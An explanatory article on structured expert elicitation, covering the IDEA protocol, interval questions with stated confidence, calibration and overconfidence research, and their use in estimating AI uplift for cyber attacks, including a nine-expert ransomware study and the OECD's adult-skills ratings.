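# Eliciting AI capability estimates as intervals with stated confidence and feedback rounds

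## What the procedure is and how its answers are judged

Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for getting numerical estimates from people when no measurement settles the question. In the form described here, each expert gives a range and a probability that the truth lies inside it, sees the other experts' answers and reasons, and then answers again. Researchers developed the procedure mainly in ecology, biosecurity and political forecasting. Since 2025 some have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the quantity being estimated is often *uplift*, the change in a person's or group's success, speed or output due to access to an AI system.

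In a hypothetical example, an organiser asks an expert what score the best publicly available AI model will have reached by the end of 2027 on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that developers use to compare models. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. She gives 40% as the lowest plausible score, 65% as the highest and 55% as her best guess, and says she is 60% confident.

The first two numbers are the limits of her interval. She would be somewhat surprised by a score of 38% or 70%, but she doesn't claim that either is impossible. The best guess is the score she would name if she could name just one. It doesn't have to be in the middle of the interval, and hers is 15 points above the lower limit and 10 points below the upper one. The last number is her probability that the true score will fall between 40% and 65%. That leaves a 40% chance of a score outside the interval, and she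 hasn't said how she would divide it between the two sides.

This is a four-step question, and the 60% is her stated confidence. In the older three-point question, the organiser fixes the confidence level beforehand, at 80% for example, and the expert chooses limits to fit it. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that if an expert is 70% certain on each of ten similar questions, the truth should lie inside seven of the ten intervals. Our expert's 60% is therefore a claim about many such answers, and the organiser has seen only one so far.

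### The steps in order

The IDEA protocol's name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. As Hemming and colleagues describe it, a panel of about 10 to 20 people goes through the following steps.

1. Each expert investigates the questions alone and sends in private first estimates with written reasons. Panel members may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not each other.
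2. An analyst corrects obvious slips (a best guess typed into the wrong box, kilograms entered as tonnes), converts the intervals to a common confidence level and returns a graph of everyone's answers under codenames, together with the group average and the comments.
3. A facilitator leads a discussion. He or she picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The panel tries to clear up different readings of the question and to examine the evidence, and nobody has to agree with anybody.
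4. The experts answer the same questions a second time, again privately. They are free to leave their numbers as they were.
5. The analyst combines the second estimates by a formula, most often by averaging the lower limits, the best guesses and the upper limits separately.

With one group of experts and no more than 20 to 30 questions, the procedure takes two to six weeks, depending on whether the experts meet in person or work remotely. Preparing for it can take another two weeks to four months.

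In the guide's worked example from ecology, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on Rib Reef, part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or lower, but the remaining expert's guess raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The example illustrates the steps well but is weak evidence that they work, because Hemming and colleagues chose a single question to show the method, and taking the median of the first-round guesses would have given 0.50 or lower without any discussion.

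Between rounds, the starfish panel received peer feedback, meaning the other experts' estimates and reasons. In outcome feedback, the organiser tells experts the true value, or how often their own past intervals contained it. From peer feedback, an expert may discover that she misread the question or that a colleague knows of a study she had missed. But she can't discover that her intervals are too narrow if her colleagues' are too narrow as well. To learn that, she needs checked answers, which usually aren't available for the questions that organisers convene a panel to answer. Organisers can supply some through practice questions about things that resolve quickly, such as the weather or stock prices.

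### Calibration, hit rate and width

Suppose the true score at the end of 2027 is 58%, which falls within our expert's interval. We can't yet judge from this one result whether she is well calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and hit rate, which is the share of intervals that turn out to contain the true value. On one question, her hit rate can only be 0% or 100%, so it can't match her stated confidence of 60%. We couldn't judge her calibration from a single miss either, since she allowed a 40% chance of one.

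Now let her answer nine more questions of the same sort about other benchmarks, always with 60% confidence. All the figures are invented.

| Question | Her interval (%) | True score (%) | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40–65 | 58 | yes |
| 2 | 20–40 | 46 | no |
| 3 | 70–85 | 91 | no |
| 4 | 10–30 | 24 | yes |
| 5 | 55–80 | 83 | no |
| 6 | 30–50 | 33 | yes |
| 7 | 60–75 | 52 | no |
| 8 | 5–20 | 31 | no |
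| 9 | 45–70 | 66 | yes |
| 10 | 25–45 | 62 | no |

Four of the ten intervals contain the truth, a hit rate of 40%. Interval overconfidence is stated confidence minus hit rate, when the result is positive, so hers is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) found average overconfidence of 11.9 points among public health experts and ecologists, whose 80% intervals had a hit rate of 68.1%.

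Overconfidence can come from intervals that are too high or too low, as well as from intervals that are too narrow. In five of her six misses, the true value was above the interval, so at least part of her problem is that she underestimates the models. If she had placed every interval seven points higher without widening any, six of the ten would have contained the truth and her calibration would have been perfect.

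Ten answers are also a very small sample. If her 60% were exactly right and the questions were independent of one another, she would still score four hits or fewer about one time in six, and exactly six only about one time in four. But questions about AI are often far from independent, because one general advance in the models can push all ten scores past her upper limits in the same year. Ten misses would then be closer to one large mistake than to ten separate ones.

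Another weakness of calibration is that an expert can be well calibrated without knowing anything. Suppose a colleague of our expert answers every question with "between 0% and 100%" and states 100% confidence. He is perfectly calibrated because he is always right, but his answers are useless because every benchmark score falls in that range. He could even match a stated confidence of 60% by giving that range six times out of ten and an implausible, tiny range the other four. This is why anyone who judges intervals also looks at their width, the distance from the lower limit to the upper. If two experts are equally calibrated on the same questions, the one with the narrower intervals has told us more. Our expert's intervals are 20 points wide on average, and her colleague's are 100.

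The hit rate also doesn't measure where inside the interval the truth falls. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, works through a case in which an expert gives ten intervals with 90% confidence and nine contain the truth, so the hit rate matches the stated confidence. But all ten true values lie below the expert's middle value, nine in the lower half of the interval and one below the interval, so the expert guessed too high every time. The same answers do very badly on a stricter score that takes account of position.

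### From Delphi to IDEA

The rounds are the oldest part of the procedure. They come from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the Air Force, developed in the early 1950s. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360. The report stayed secret for ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) was the first account in a journal.

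Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features of the procedure: anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary as the group's answer. He wanted to keep dominant personalities, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform from distorting the result. Some early versions nevertheless put pressure on people whose answers differed from the group's. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a scheme with four questionnaires in which anyone whose answer lay outside the middle half of the group's answers was invited to defend or reconsider it. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that a wide first-round spread usually shrank with every further round.

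But convergence doesn't show that estimates are accurate, and nobody could check the bomb estimates. In experiments run in 1968 and published in 1969, Dalkey asked students at a Californian university almanac-style questions with known answers. Anonymous feedback improved the group's estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them worse. In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND study, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi against the standards of social science and called it unreliable and unvalidated.

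The use of intervals developed separately, in psychology. From the late 1960s, researchers asked people for ranges they were, say, 90% sure contained the true value, then counted how many did. Often only about half did. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues introduced the four-step question in 2010 to reduce this overconfidence, and Australian researchers combined it with a modified Delphi process.

They had begun with requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, which concern keeping out foreign pests and diseases. Over about ten years they tested individual steps in public health, ecology and conservation. The first test of the whole protocol was in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. IDEA differs from Dalkey's procedure in one substantive way: it brings back discussion. Hemming and colleagues defend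 this with later evidence that one round of discussion within a Delphi makes answers more accurate. The private second estimate keeps some of the protection that Dalkey wanted.

The procedure was used in other fields before it was applied to AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried IDEA with a handful of cybersecurity experts, who gave single probabilities and no intervals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) added the four-step question. Nine experts answered that question over two rounds in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Both panels dealt with cyber attacks, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists among the most developed areas of quantitative AI risk modelling.

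### Why questions about AI go to experts

People seek opinions about what AI systems can do because a test run covers only an existing model, on tasks somebody chose, and most decisions concern something else. A developer who plans safeguards for next year's model has to start before there is a model to test. A regulator who sets a limit on dangerous capabilities cares about what criminals could do with a system, which a benchmark score doesn't measure directly. Murray and colleagues write that capabilities are "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". Their panel disagreed over how much a model's success at hacking puzzles reveals about its use in writing real malware.

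Better measurement would narrow this second gap. Uplift studies compare people who do a task with an AI system's help to people who do it without. But these studies are expensive, and their results apply to only one model and soon become outdated, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out. There are still too few reports of real incidents for statistical analysis. Murray and colleagues expect experts to be needed less as evaluations more closely resemble real conditions.

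Until then, experts stand in for missing evidence, which Khodyakov (2023) describes as a common use of Delphi. Dalkey divided the material that goes into decisions into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation, which has next to none, and opinion, which covers the broad region between them. Running a panel through two rounds doesn't turn its estimates into knowledge. Most estimates of AI uplift are opinion, and some of the more distant forecasts may well be speculation.

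Numbers can give such opinions an authority they haven't earned, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. But a decision about a future model will rest on somebody's guess even if the numbers are left out. Dalkey complained that analysts usually worked with whatever good data they had and left the rest to "interpretation", where no standards applied. If the guess is an interval with a stated confidence, other people can see where they disagree with it and sometimes find out whether it was right.

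Whether an estimate can be checked depends on the question. The score that our expert was asked for will be public at the end of 2027, but how much a given model raises a criminal group's chance of success may never be known. Hemming and colleagues concede that in most cases where experts are needed, there is no way to check their accuracy or calibration. They advise testing the same experts on questions whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will, and add that the best guide to an expert's performance is past performance on closely related tasks. For AI, the organiser then has to decide which tasks count as closely related. Predicting benchmark scores well does not show that an expert can estimate a model's effects in real use, which may be what the panel is there to estimate.

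## Turning an AI capability into a quantity experts can estimate

Before a panel can start, the organiser has to replace a capability such as "how good the model is at hacking" with a quantity that experts can give a lowest and a highest value for. This could be a test score, a difference between two groups of people or the share of attacks that succeed. The choice also determines how much anyone can check afterwards.

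| Kind of quantity | Example | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Soon observable | A model's score on a test that nobody has released yet | The score, and so the experts' hit rates |
| Observable at a cost | The difference in success between people with and without the model in a controlled trial | The trial's result, if somebody pays for the trial |
| Never directly observed | The share of attacks by a class of criminals that would succeed if they had a model that doesn't exist | Only indirect signs, such as a change in reported attacks |

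Test scores are an easy quantity to use because an organiser could ask a panel thirty questions about them and know within a year how often each member's intervals contained the actual score.

Uplift is harder to check because somebody has to run a trial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes registering predictions before cybersecurity uplift trials report their results, and says this is likely to be the least noisy check available. But Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can realistically test how much a model helps the most capable state hackers spy on a defence contractor.

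An organiser can check an estimate of attackers' success rate with a hypothetical model only by looking for its consequences. One of the project's risk models predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve every task in the BountyBench benchmark, and the rise should be large enough for security firms to see. Even if attacks do rise, the cause will be hard to establish because AI models and attacks are changing at the same time. If a predicted tenfold rise in damage failed to appear, that would count against the estimates, although better defences could also explain it.

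### What an interval around a probability means

Suppose an expert says the chance of a ransomware group breaking into a particular company next year is between 20% and 45%, with a best guess of 30% and 70% confidence in the interval. At the end of the year, we can see whether a break-in happened, but no record will show whether the true chance was inside her interval. We therefore can't mark the interval as a hit or a miss, and even a hundred such answers wouldn't give us a hit rate. We can check her best guesses across many questions, because about 30% of the events to which she gives a 30% chance should happen.

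The usual fix is to ask experts for a frequency, such as "Of all attempts by such groups on companies of this size next year, what share will succeed?" That share has a true value, and a representative sample of 200 attempts would give it to within a few percentage points.

The organiser still has to say whether the interval is for the underlying rate or for the result of a particular set of attempts. If the underlying rate is 30%, ten independent attempts will produce between one and five successes about 92% of the time. An expert who knew the rate perfectly would give a very narrow interval for it, but would need one from 10% to 50% for the share of successes in the next ten attempts. Two experts with the same knowledge could give very different intervals because they read the question differently.

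In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the interval is meant to express the expert's uncertainty about the rate, not the variation between attacks. The four questions it prints for human experts don't mention this distinction. The prompt for language models standing in for experts is clearer and specifies the mean chance of success across attempts that vary with the attacker's skill and the target's defences.

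A question about a frequency has a true answer, but nobody will observe it if the attackers in the question have a model that doesn't exist. An interval is still useful because it shows how sure an expert is of the rate, which a best guess doesn't. Suppose Ana and Ben both put an attack's chance of success at 30%. Ana has years of records and is almost certain that the rate is 30%. Ben has no records and thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 55%. They would accept the same bet on a single attack, but Ana thinks there is a 3% chance that ten attacks in a row will all fail, while Ben thinks there is a 30% chance. That difference would matter to anyone insuring ten companies.

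A few observed attacks would also move Ben's estimate a long way but hardly change Ana's. So the intervals help an organiser decide where more research would be worth the money, which is one of the uses the methodology paper proposes. They are worth keeping as statements of how much an expert thinks she knows, but nobody has tested their stated confidence.

### The case for alternatives to probability

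In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that probability is often the wrong tool when ignorance matters more than chance. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the chance of rolling a star might be 1/3. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower bound the Belief in a star and the upper bound its Plausibility, and the gap between them reflects what we don't know about the unseen sides.

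He suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers and a third part, ignorance, add up to one. For the die, the three parts are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. To get a probability, Lohn divides the evidence in favour by the total evidence on both sides, which gives 1/3 again.

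One of Lohn's examples uses two groups that estimated the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would then assign 49.95% to evidence against it and 50% to ignorance, while the worried group would assign 0.15% and 99.8%. They would be disagreeing about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. The two probabilities alone aren't enough to tell whether the groups' Beliefs differ. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups actually thought this way, and their stated reasons suggest to him that their Beliefs differed too.

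A four-step question captures some of this. Someone who understood the die could answer that the chance of a star is between 17% and 67%, with a best guess of 33% and 100% confidence. Those limits are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility. He warns that they don't always work as limits on a probability, especially after an analyst combines conflicting expert judgments. His conversion formula can also give strange results, such as a probability of 100% when an expert assigns 25% to evidence for an event, nothing to evidence against it and 75% to ignorance.

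Lohn concedes that the rules for combining such answers can give conflicting results and sometimes produce paradoxes. Experts may also be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had more practice with probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication. His two extra questions seem useful and easy to add for unprecedented events such as an AI catastrophe. But he says that methods based on probability are often appropriate for common cyber intrusions, the field in which SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, tried intervals.

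### The nine-expert cyber study

In the SaferAI-led study of December 2025, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team built nine attack scenarios but gave the human panel only one. In that scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application. The group copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, typically about $100,000.

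The team calculated yearly damage from four factors: the number of such groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage when it does. To estimate the chance of success, they divided an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. These steps included getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. Experts estimated the chance that each step would succeed, assuming the attack had got that far. Because every step has to succeed, the team multiplied these estimates.

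Splitting a question like this gives experts narrower steps that are easier to think about, and their answers show where attackers are likely to get stuck. But the methodology paper warns that experts may imagine different routes through the same step, and that a fixed list of steps misses routes an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate. Multiplying the steps' probabilities also magnifies any error they share. With seven steps, raising the estimate for each from 80% to 90% raises the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds from 21% to 48%.

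The questions used benchmark tasks to describe AI capability. The experts assumed that a particular task was the hardest one a model could solve, then estimated each factor for criminals with full access to that model. The methodology paper defines "hardest" to mean that the model solves that task and the easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and mostly fails at anything harder. For some factors the tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and for others from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

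Under that condition, the expert had to infer from one puzzle what else the model could do, decide how a criminal group would use it, and judge how far that would get them against a small company's defences. With ten factors and five tasks for each, she had to do this about 50 times per round. Each estimate needed four numbers and a written reason, so she gave about 200 numbers per round. To save effort, the team left out any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

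The questions are in an appendix to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, in this order, and each of the first three begins with "Realistically":

1. For the lowest value: "what do you think the lowest plausible value for [event X] will be?"
2. For the highest value: the same question, with "highest" in place of "lowest".
3. For the best guess: "what is your best guess for [event X]?"
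4. For the stated confidence: "How confident are you that your interval, from lowest to highest, could capture" the truth? The expert enters a number between 50% and 100%.

The main text of the same paper lists the best guess first, so anyone who copies the method should work from the appendix. The wording also has two weaknesses. First, an event's frequency or cost has a value but the event itself doesn't, so "event X" leaves the expert to work out which quantity the organiser means. Second, "could capture" is weaker than "contains". An expert might be 95% sure that her interval could contain the truth and only 70% sure that it does.

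### Where the answers went wrong or varied

One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, the value that the team had supplied for a world without AI. Taken literally, this would mean that access to AI had reduced the factor. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may instead have thought it was wrong. An organiser who asks only for the value with AI can't tell which explanation is right unless it is clear from the expert's written reason. Asking each expert for their own baseline as well would help.

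*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* offers limited evidence that experts notice bad baselines. The team sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities for a ransomware scenario and warned him that some might be false. They had falsified three, along with the reasons given for them. He disagreed with all three, but where the team had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, he called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The appendix gives only his comments on the three false values, so we can't tell how often he objected to the genuine ones.

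Another member of the nine-expert panel gave the same answer for all five tasks on one risk factor, although the other experts generally expected a model that solves harder tasks to help attackers more. The identical answers could reflect fatigue after dozens of similar questions, or a considered view that something other than AI limits that factor. Murray and colleagues worry that the other experts may have felt obliged to make their estimates rise from one task to the next, because they saw all the task descriptions together.

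The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues note that the 100% limit on probabilities could explain the difference, so the smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean that experts know more about the chances of success. If a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, an expert can't estimate that AI will triple that rate, but can estimate that the number of groups will triple or grow tenfold. A small spread near the limit can also hide a large disagreement, because an expert who answers 90% expects ten times as many failures as one who answers 99%.

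Estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more relevant to the steps it was paired with, or the five chosen tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty. The design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The OECD's adult-skills questions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had trouble with wording several years earlier, on a problem that looks much easier. In a 2016 pilot, it asked computer scientists to say yes, no or maybe to whether the AI technology of the day could answer the questions in its international test of adult literacy and numeracy. To define "the technology of the day", the group agreed to imagine a development team with one year and $1 million.

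Baret, Révai and colleagues report that when the project repeated the exercise in 2021, the experts understood the task differently. Some judged whether a system could answer these particular questions. Others treated the questions as samples of a broad skill and judged whether a system could have that skill, which is much harder. Some also thought $1 million was unrealistic for a commercial project. The experts' ratings on the numeracy questions differed, but their written reasons and discussion showed that they broadly agreed about what AI could do. So at least part of the spread came from the question rather than from different views of the technology. The experts' specialisms also contributed, because someone who works on language may not know the latest results in computer vision.

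The project sensibly responded by giving experts a description of what each test measures, with sample questions, and telling them to imagine one system for the whole test instead of a separate one for every item. The experts' understanding improved, but their ratings still varied considerably. Advisers to the project also favoured a new question: "How confident are you that your AI system could carry out this task?" A single scale would cover both the system's ability and the expert's certainty. This saves time but loses information, because an answer of 50% could mean that the system would succeed half the time or that the expert has no idea.

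The organisers invited experts to revise their ratings after the discussion. None did, although many said in the meeting how they would change them. Recruiting was also difficult. For a survey based on a school science test, the project contacted 170 experienced computer scientists and got 18 completed questionnaires. More than half of those offered only an €800 fee completed the survey, but fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship did.

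The project eventually turned to direct measures such as benchmarks, which the experts had already been citing to justify their ratings. Baret and colleagues still see a place for expert judgement where no direct measure exists. The episode also shows that a quantity experts once had to estimate can become measurable. In 2016, somebody would have had to build a system to find out whether AI could answer the test. An organiser can now give the questions to a general-purpose model, so there is little reason to ask a panel.

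### A checklist for wording

Most of these misunderstandings involve a detail that the organiser left open and the experts filled in differently. A question about an AI capability should specify seven such details.

1. System and access. Give the model's name and version, or define the hypothetical one, and list its tools. Say whether its safeguards are on. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had found a way round them.
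2. Number of attempts. A group with a 20% chance per attempt has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.
3. User skill. "A cybercriminal" could be an amateur with $1,000 or a syndicate with $1 million.
4. Time allowed. State the hours or months of work, including any preparation, and the budget if money could replace time.
5. Opponent. Describe the target's defences, and say whether the defenders may improve them or use AI themselves. The nine-expert study held defences fixed.
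6. Date. Fix the period that the question covers, because both models and defences change quickly.
7. Rule for settling the answer. Say what counts as success, who decides and when the question becomes void. The reviewer who saw the falsified estimates remarked that criminals who get about 60% of the data they wanted can often still extort money. Under a rule that required them to take everything, the same attack would count as a failure.

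"How much will AI help criminals break into small companies?" settles none of these. Here is a version that does, built around an invented trial:

> A laboratory will recruit 200 professional security testers with two to five years' experience and randomly divide them into two equal groups. One group may use the 1 February 2027 version of Model M, with web access and its safeguards switched off. The other may use the web but no AI system. Between 1 March and 30 April 2027, each tester will make one eight-hour attempt to gain administrator rights on a copy of a 100-employee company's network. The network will have all security updates issued by 1 January 2027 and commercial monitoring software, but no human defender. Among testers who complete their attempt, how many percentage points higher will the success rate be with Model M than without it? A negative number means a lower rate with Model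 M. The laboratory will use its access logs to determine whether each attempt succeeded. The question is void if fewer than 80 testers in either group finish.

An organiser can put this to experts in the four-step form and check their intervals in May 2027. The intervals have to allow for chance, because the question is about the observed difference between the groups. With 100 testers in each group and true success rates of 20% and 30%, chance would typically shift that difference by about six percentage points in either direction.

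The new question is also much narrower than the old one, because it covers security testers rather than criminals, who can choose an easier company or come back next week. An organiser who wants to know about criminals still needs a second estimate, of how far the trial's result applies to them, and has no comparable way to check that estimate.

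## Asking for the lowest, highest and best values and the confidence

Even when a question is fully specified, people tend to answer it with intervals that are too narrow. Their 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about 50% of the time, according to Haran's doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, which cites *Overconfidence* by Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999). Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, but experts make the same mistake in their own fields. Haran describes how leading researchers predicted the rate of climate change with ranges that hardly overlapped, and if two ranges don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong. *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh and Begg, 2018) points to similar overconfidence in the oil industry's actual predictions.

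### Why the intervals are too narrow

The oldest explanation is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number already in mind. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people start from their best guess and move outwards, but not far enough. Welsh and Begg offer a reason for stopping early. Suppose the expert who gave a best guess of 55% for a benchmark score would find anything from 30% to 40% reasonable as the lowest plausible score. Moving down from 55%, she reaches 40% first and stops there. If she does the same on the way up, she ends up with the narrowest interval she finds reasonable.

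Another possible cause of overconfidence, which requires no vanity or wishful thinking, is that people remember only a few relevant cases and take them for the full range. Suppose the expert recalls the scores on five similar benchmarks and uses the lowest and highest as her limits. Even if those five are a fair sample, there is only a two in three chance that the new score will fall between them, because it is equally likely to have any rank among the six scores and falls outside her limits if it ranks first or last. She would need to remember 19 cases to raise that chance to 90%.

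Experts may also give narrow intervals because they want to be useful, even without any professional reward for sounding sure. Yaniv and Foster, whose work Welsh and Begg summarise, argued that people knowingly give up some accuracy to provide a more informative answer. Mandelkern and a co-author make a similar argument in an online essay. In their example, Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe, Don or Ron" is the only guess that is sure to be right, but it doesn't help anyone who asks who will win.

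Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If anchoring is the cause, the organiser should ask for the limits before the best guess. If the cause is a small sample of memories, asking about the two limits separately should make the expert search her memory twice. If she narrows her interval to be informative, she could keep that interval and state a lower confidence in it. Welsh and Begg report that neither warnings about overconfidence nor appeals to give wider ranges have helped much.

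### The 2010 experiments

The four-step question uses the first and last of these remedies and has a separate question for each limit. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried it in three small studies. In two of them, groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and other public health experts predicted infectious disease rates. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists made predictions about marine invertebrate populations.

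Because the experts chose their own confidence, one might be 60% sure of an interval and another 90% sure. To compare the intervals, an analyst has to convert them to a common level, here 80%, usually by stretching or shrinking each one in proportion to its stated confidence. The 68.1% hit rate is for the converted intervals, so it depends partly on the conversion. If the conversion stretches the less confident intervals too little, it causes some of the misses itself.

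The experts were overconfident by 11.9 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 20.3. At those limits, their 80% intervals would contain the truth between 59.7% and 76.5% of the time. With 79 experts in all, the studies were too small to show whether overconfidence was nearly solved or still a serious problem.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared the four-step question with the three-point question in their second and third studies. This is a fairer test than comparing their result with previous studies, which they call a substantial improvement, because those studies asked different people different questions. Experts given the four-step question were less overconfident, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.61 (the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals). If overconfidence follows a bell curve, the average expert given the four-step question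 did better than about 73% of those given the three-point question. But the 95% confidence interval for *d*, from 0.04 to 1.18, allows anything from 52%, which is practically no advantage, to 88%. The four-step question is probably better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

This comparison also gives evidence about only one of the remedies. In both formats, experts gave the limits before their best guess, so the order of the questions can't explain the difference. The obvious candidate explanation is the last step, in which the expert states her own confidence.

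### Letting experts choose their own confidence

Haran reviews several other formats that separate the interval from a fixed confidence level, and all of them also reduced overconfidence modestly without removing it. In some, people judge the probability of a ready-made interval. In others, one group makes the intervals and a second group says how confident it is in them, or people adjust an interval until it fits the required level. When people went back to making intervals in the traditional way, they were as overconfident as before.

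Gigerenzer and others argued that people naturally think in frequencies, so the apparent overconfidence comes from asking about the probability of one-off events. If so, the overconfidence should disappear when people consider how often their ranges have contained the truth. Welsh and Begg reply that people are better at evaluating ranges than at producing them, but are still somewhat overconfident when they do so.

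People who choose their own confidence level can also be badly overconfident. Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008), in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, showed 36 students at the University of Adelaide pictures containing 100 to 300 circles. For each picture, the students estimated the minimum and maximum number of circles and said how confident they were in that range. Their confidence averaged 75.5%, but only 27.1% of their ranges contained the true number, so they were overconfident by about 48 percentage points.

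This result is extreme, and the students may not have tried very hard. The midpoints of their ranges did not correlate with the true numbers, and the researchers discarded about one trial in eighteen because students seemed to have misunderstood or given deliberately wrong answers. An expert on infectious diseases should do better in her own field. Still, the students were as free to express doubt as the experts in the 2010 studies, and they expressed little.

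It is also unclear whether judging a probability is easier than producing an interval. In *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* by Budescu and Du (2007), the same people used identical information to judge the chance that a stock would reach a certain price and to give an interval for that stock's future price. When Budescu and Du measured calibration in the same way for both kinds of answer, they found no evidence that either was worse. Some of the advantage that earlier researchers found for probability judgements may therefore come from how they scored the answers.

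### Whether the limits should come first

The usual argument for asking for the limits first is that the expert then has to think about extreme cases before committing to a best guess. Early tests of how the order affects intervals gave conflicting results. Welsh and colleagues note that Russo and Schoemaker found more overconfidence when the best guess came first, as the anchoring theory predicts, while Block and Harper, and later Juslin and his co-authors, found less overconfidence with that order. Block and Harper used printed booklets, so they couldn't be sure that people answered in the printed order.

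Welsh and colleagues avoided that problem with software that unlocked one question at a time. When their students had to give a best guess first, the ranges averaged 84.7 circles wide, compared to 100.3 without one. The hit rate fell from 27.1% to 23.8%, and stated confidence fell by about as much. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Three online experiments published in 2020 tested the order directly, with almost the same wording that the cybersecurity panel in the SaferAI-led study later used. The researchers randomly assigned American and Canadian adults to give their best guess either before or after the lowest and highest values and the confidence. Each person answered 18 questions with percentages. Six were general knowledge questions, such as what share of an adult's bones are in the head. The other twelve were about the survey's own participants, such as what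 share had stroked a cat in the past three days, so nobody could look up the answers.

The order made no significant difference to the width of the intervals, the stated confidence or the hit rate. After conversion to 80% confidence, the intervals contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments. These rates are close to the 68.1% that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues got from experts, but the questions were too different for us to conclude much from this.

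Asking for the limits first may have slightly improved best guesses. Eight of nine tests found no significant effect, but pooling all three experiments showed a small benefit (*d* = 0.285, 95% confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453). Pooling one's own experiments after seeing the results is a weak method, and the researchers warn of its risks.

These experiments are the best evidence on question order, but they have limits. The participants were members of the public whose pay didn't depend on their accuracy. The researchers also analysed only 550 of the 1,312 people they recruited, after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave incoherent answers, among others. Experts who know about extreme cases might gain more from thinking about them first. Still, the results weaken the anchoring explanation, at least the version in which experts anchor on a best guess they have just written down.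 Experts may already have a best guess in mind before anyone asks for it, in which case no order of questions can keep them from anchoring on it.

So it probably matters little for calibration that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the questions in two different orders.

### Rival ways of asking

An organiser could also fix several confidence levels at once. Budescu and Du asked for 50%, 70% and 90% intervals and a median, the value that the price was as likely to exceed as not. The 90% intervals were too narrow, the 70% intervals were about right, and the 50% intervals were too wide, containing the truth more than half the time. The 50% result counts against the claim by Mandelkern and his co-author that interval questions virtually never produce intervals that are too wide.

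People may not change the width of their intervals enough when the requested confidence changes. If an expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, her 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as her 50% interval, and an organiser can check this by asking for both. Asking for 70% intervals wouldn't reliably prevent overconfidence, though. In the 2020 experiments, people chose confidence levels that averaged between 71% and 77% and were still clearly overconfident.

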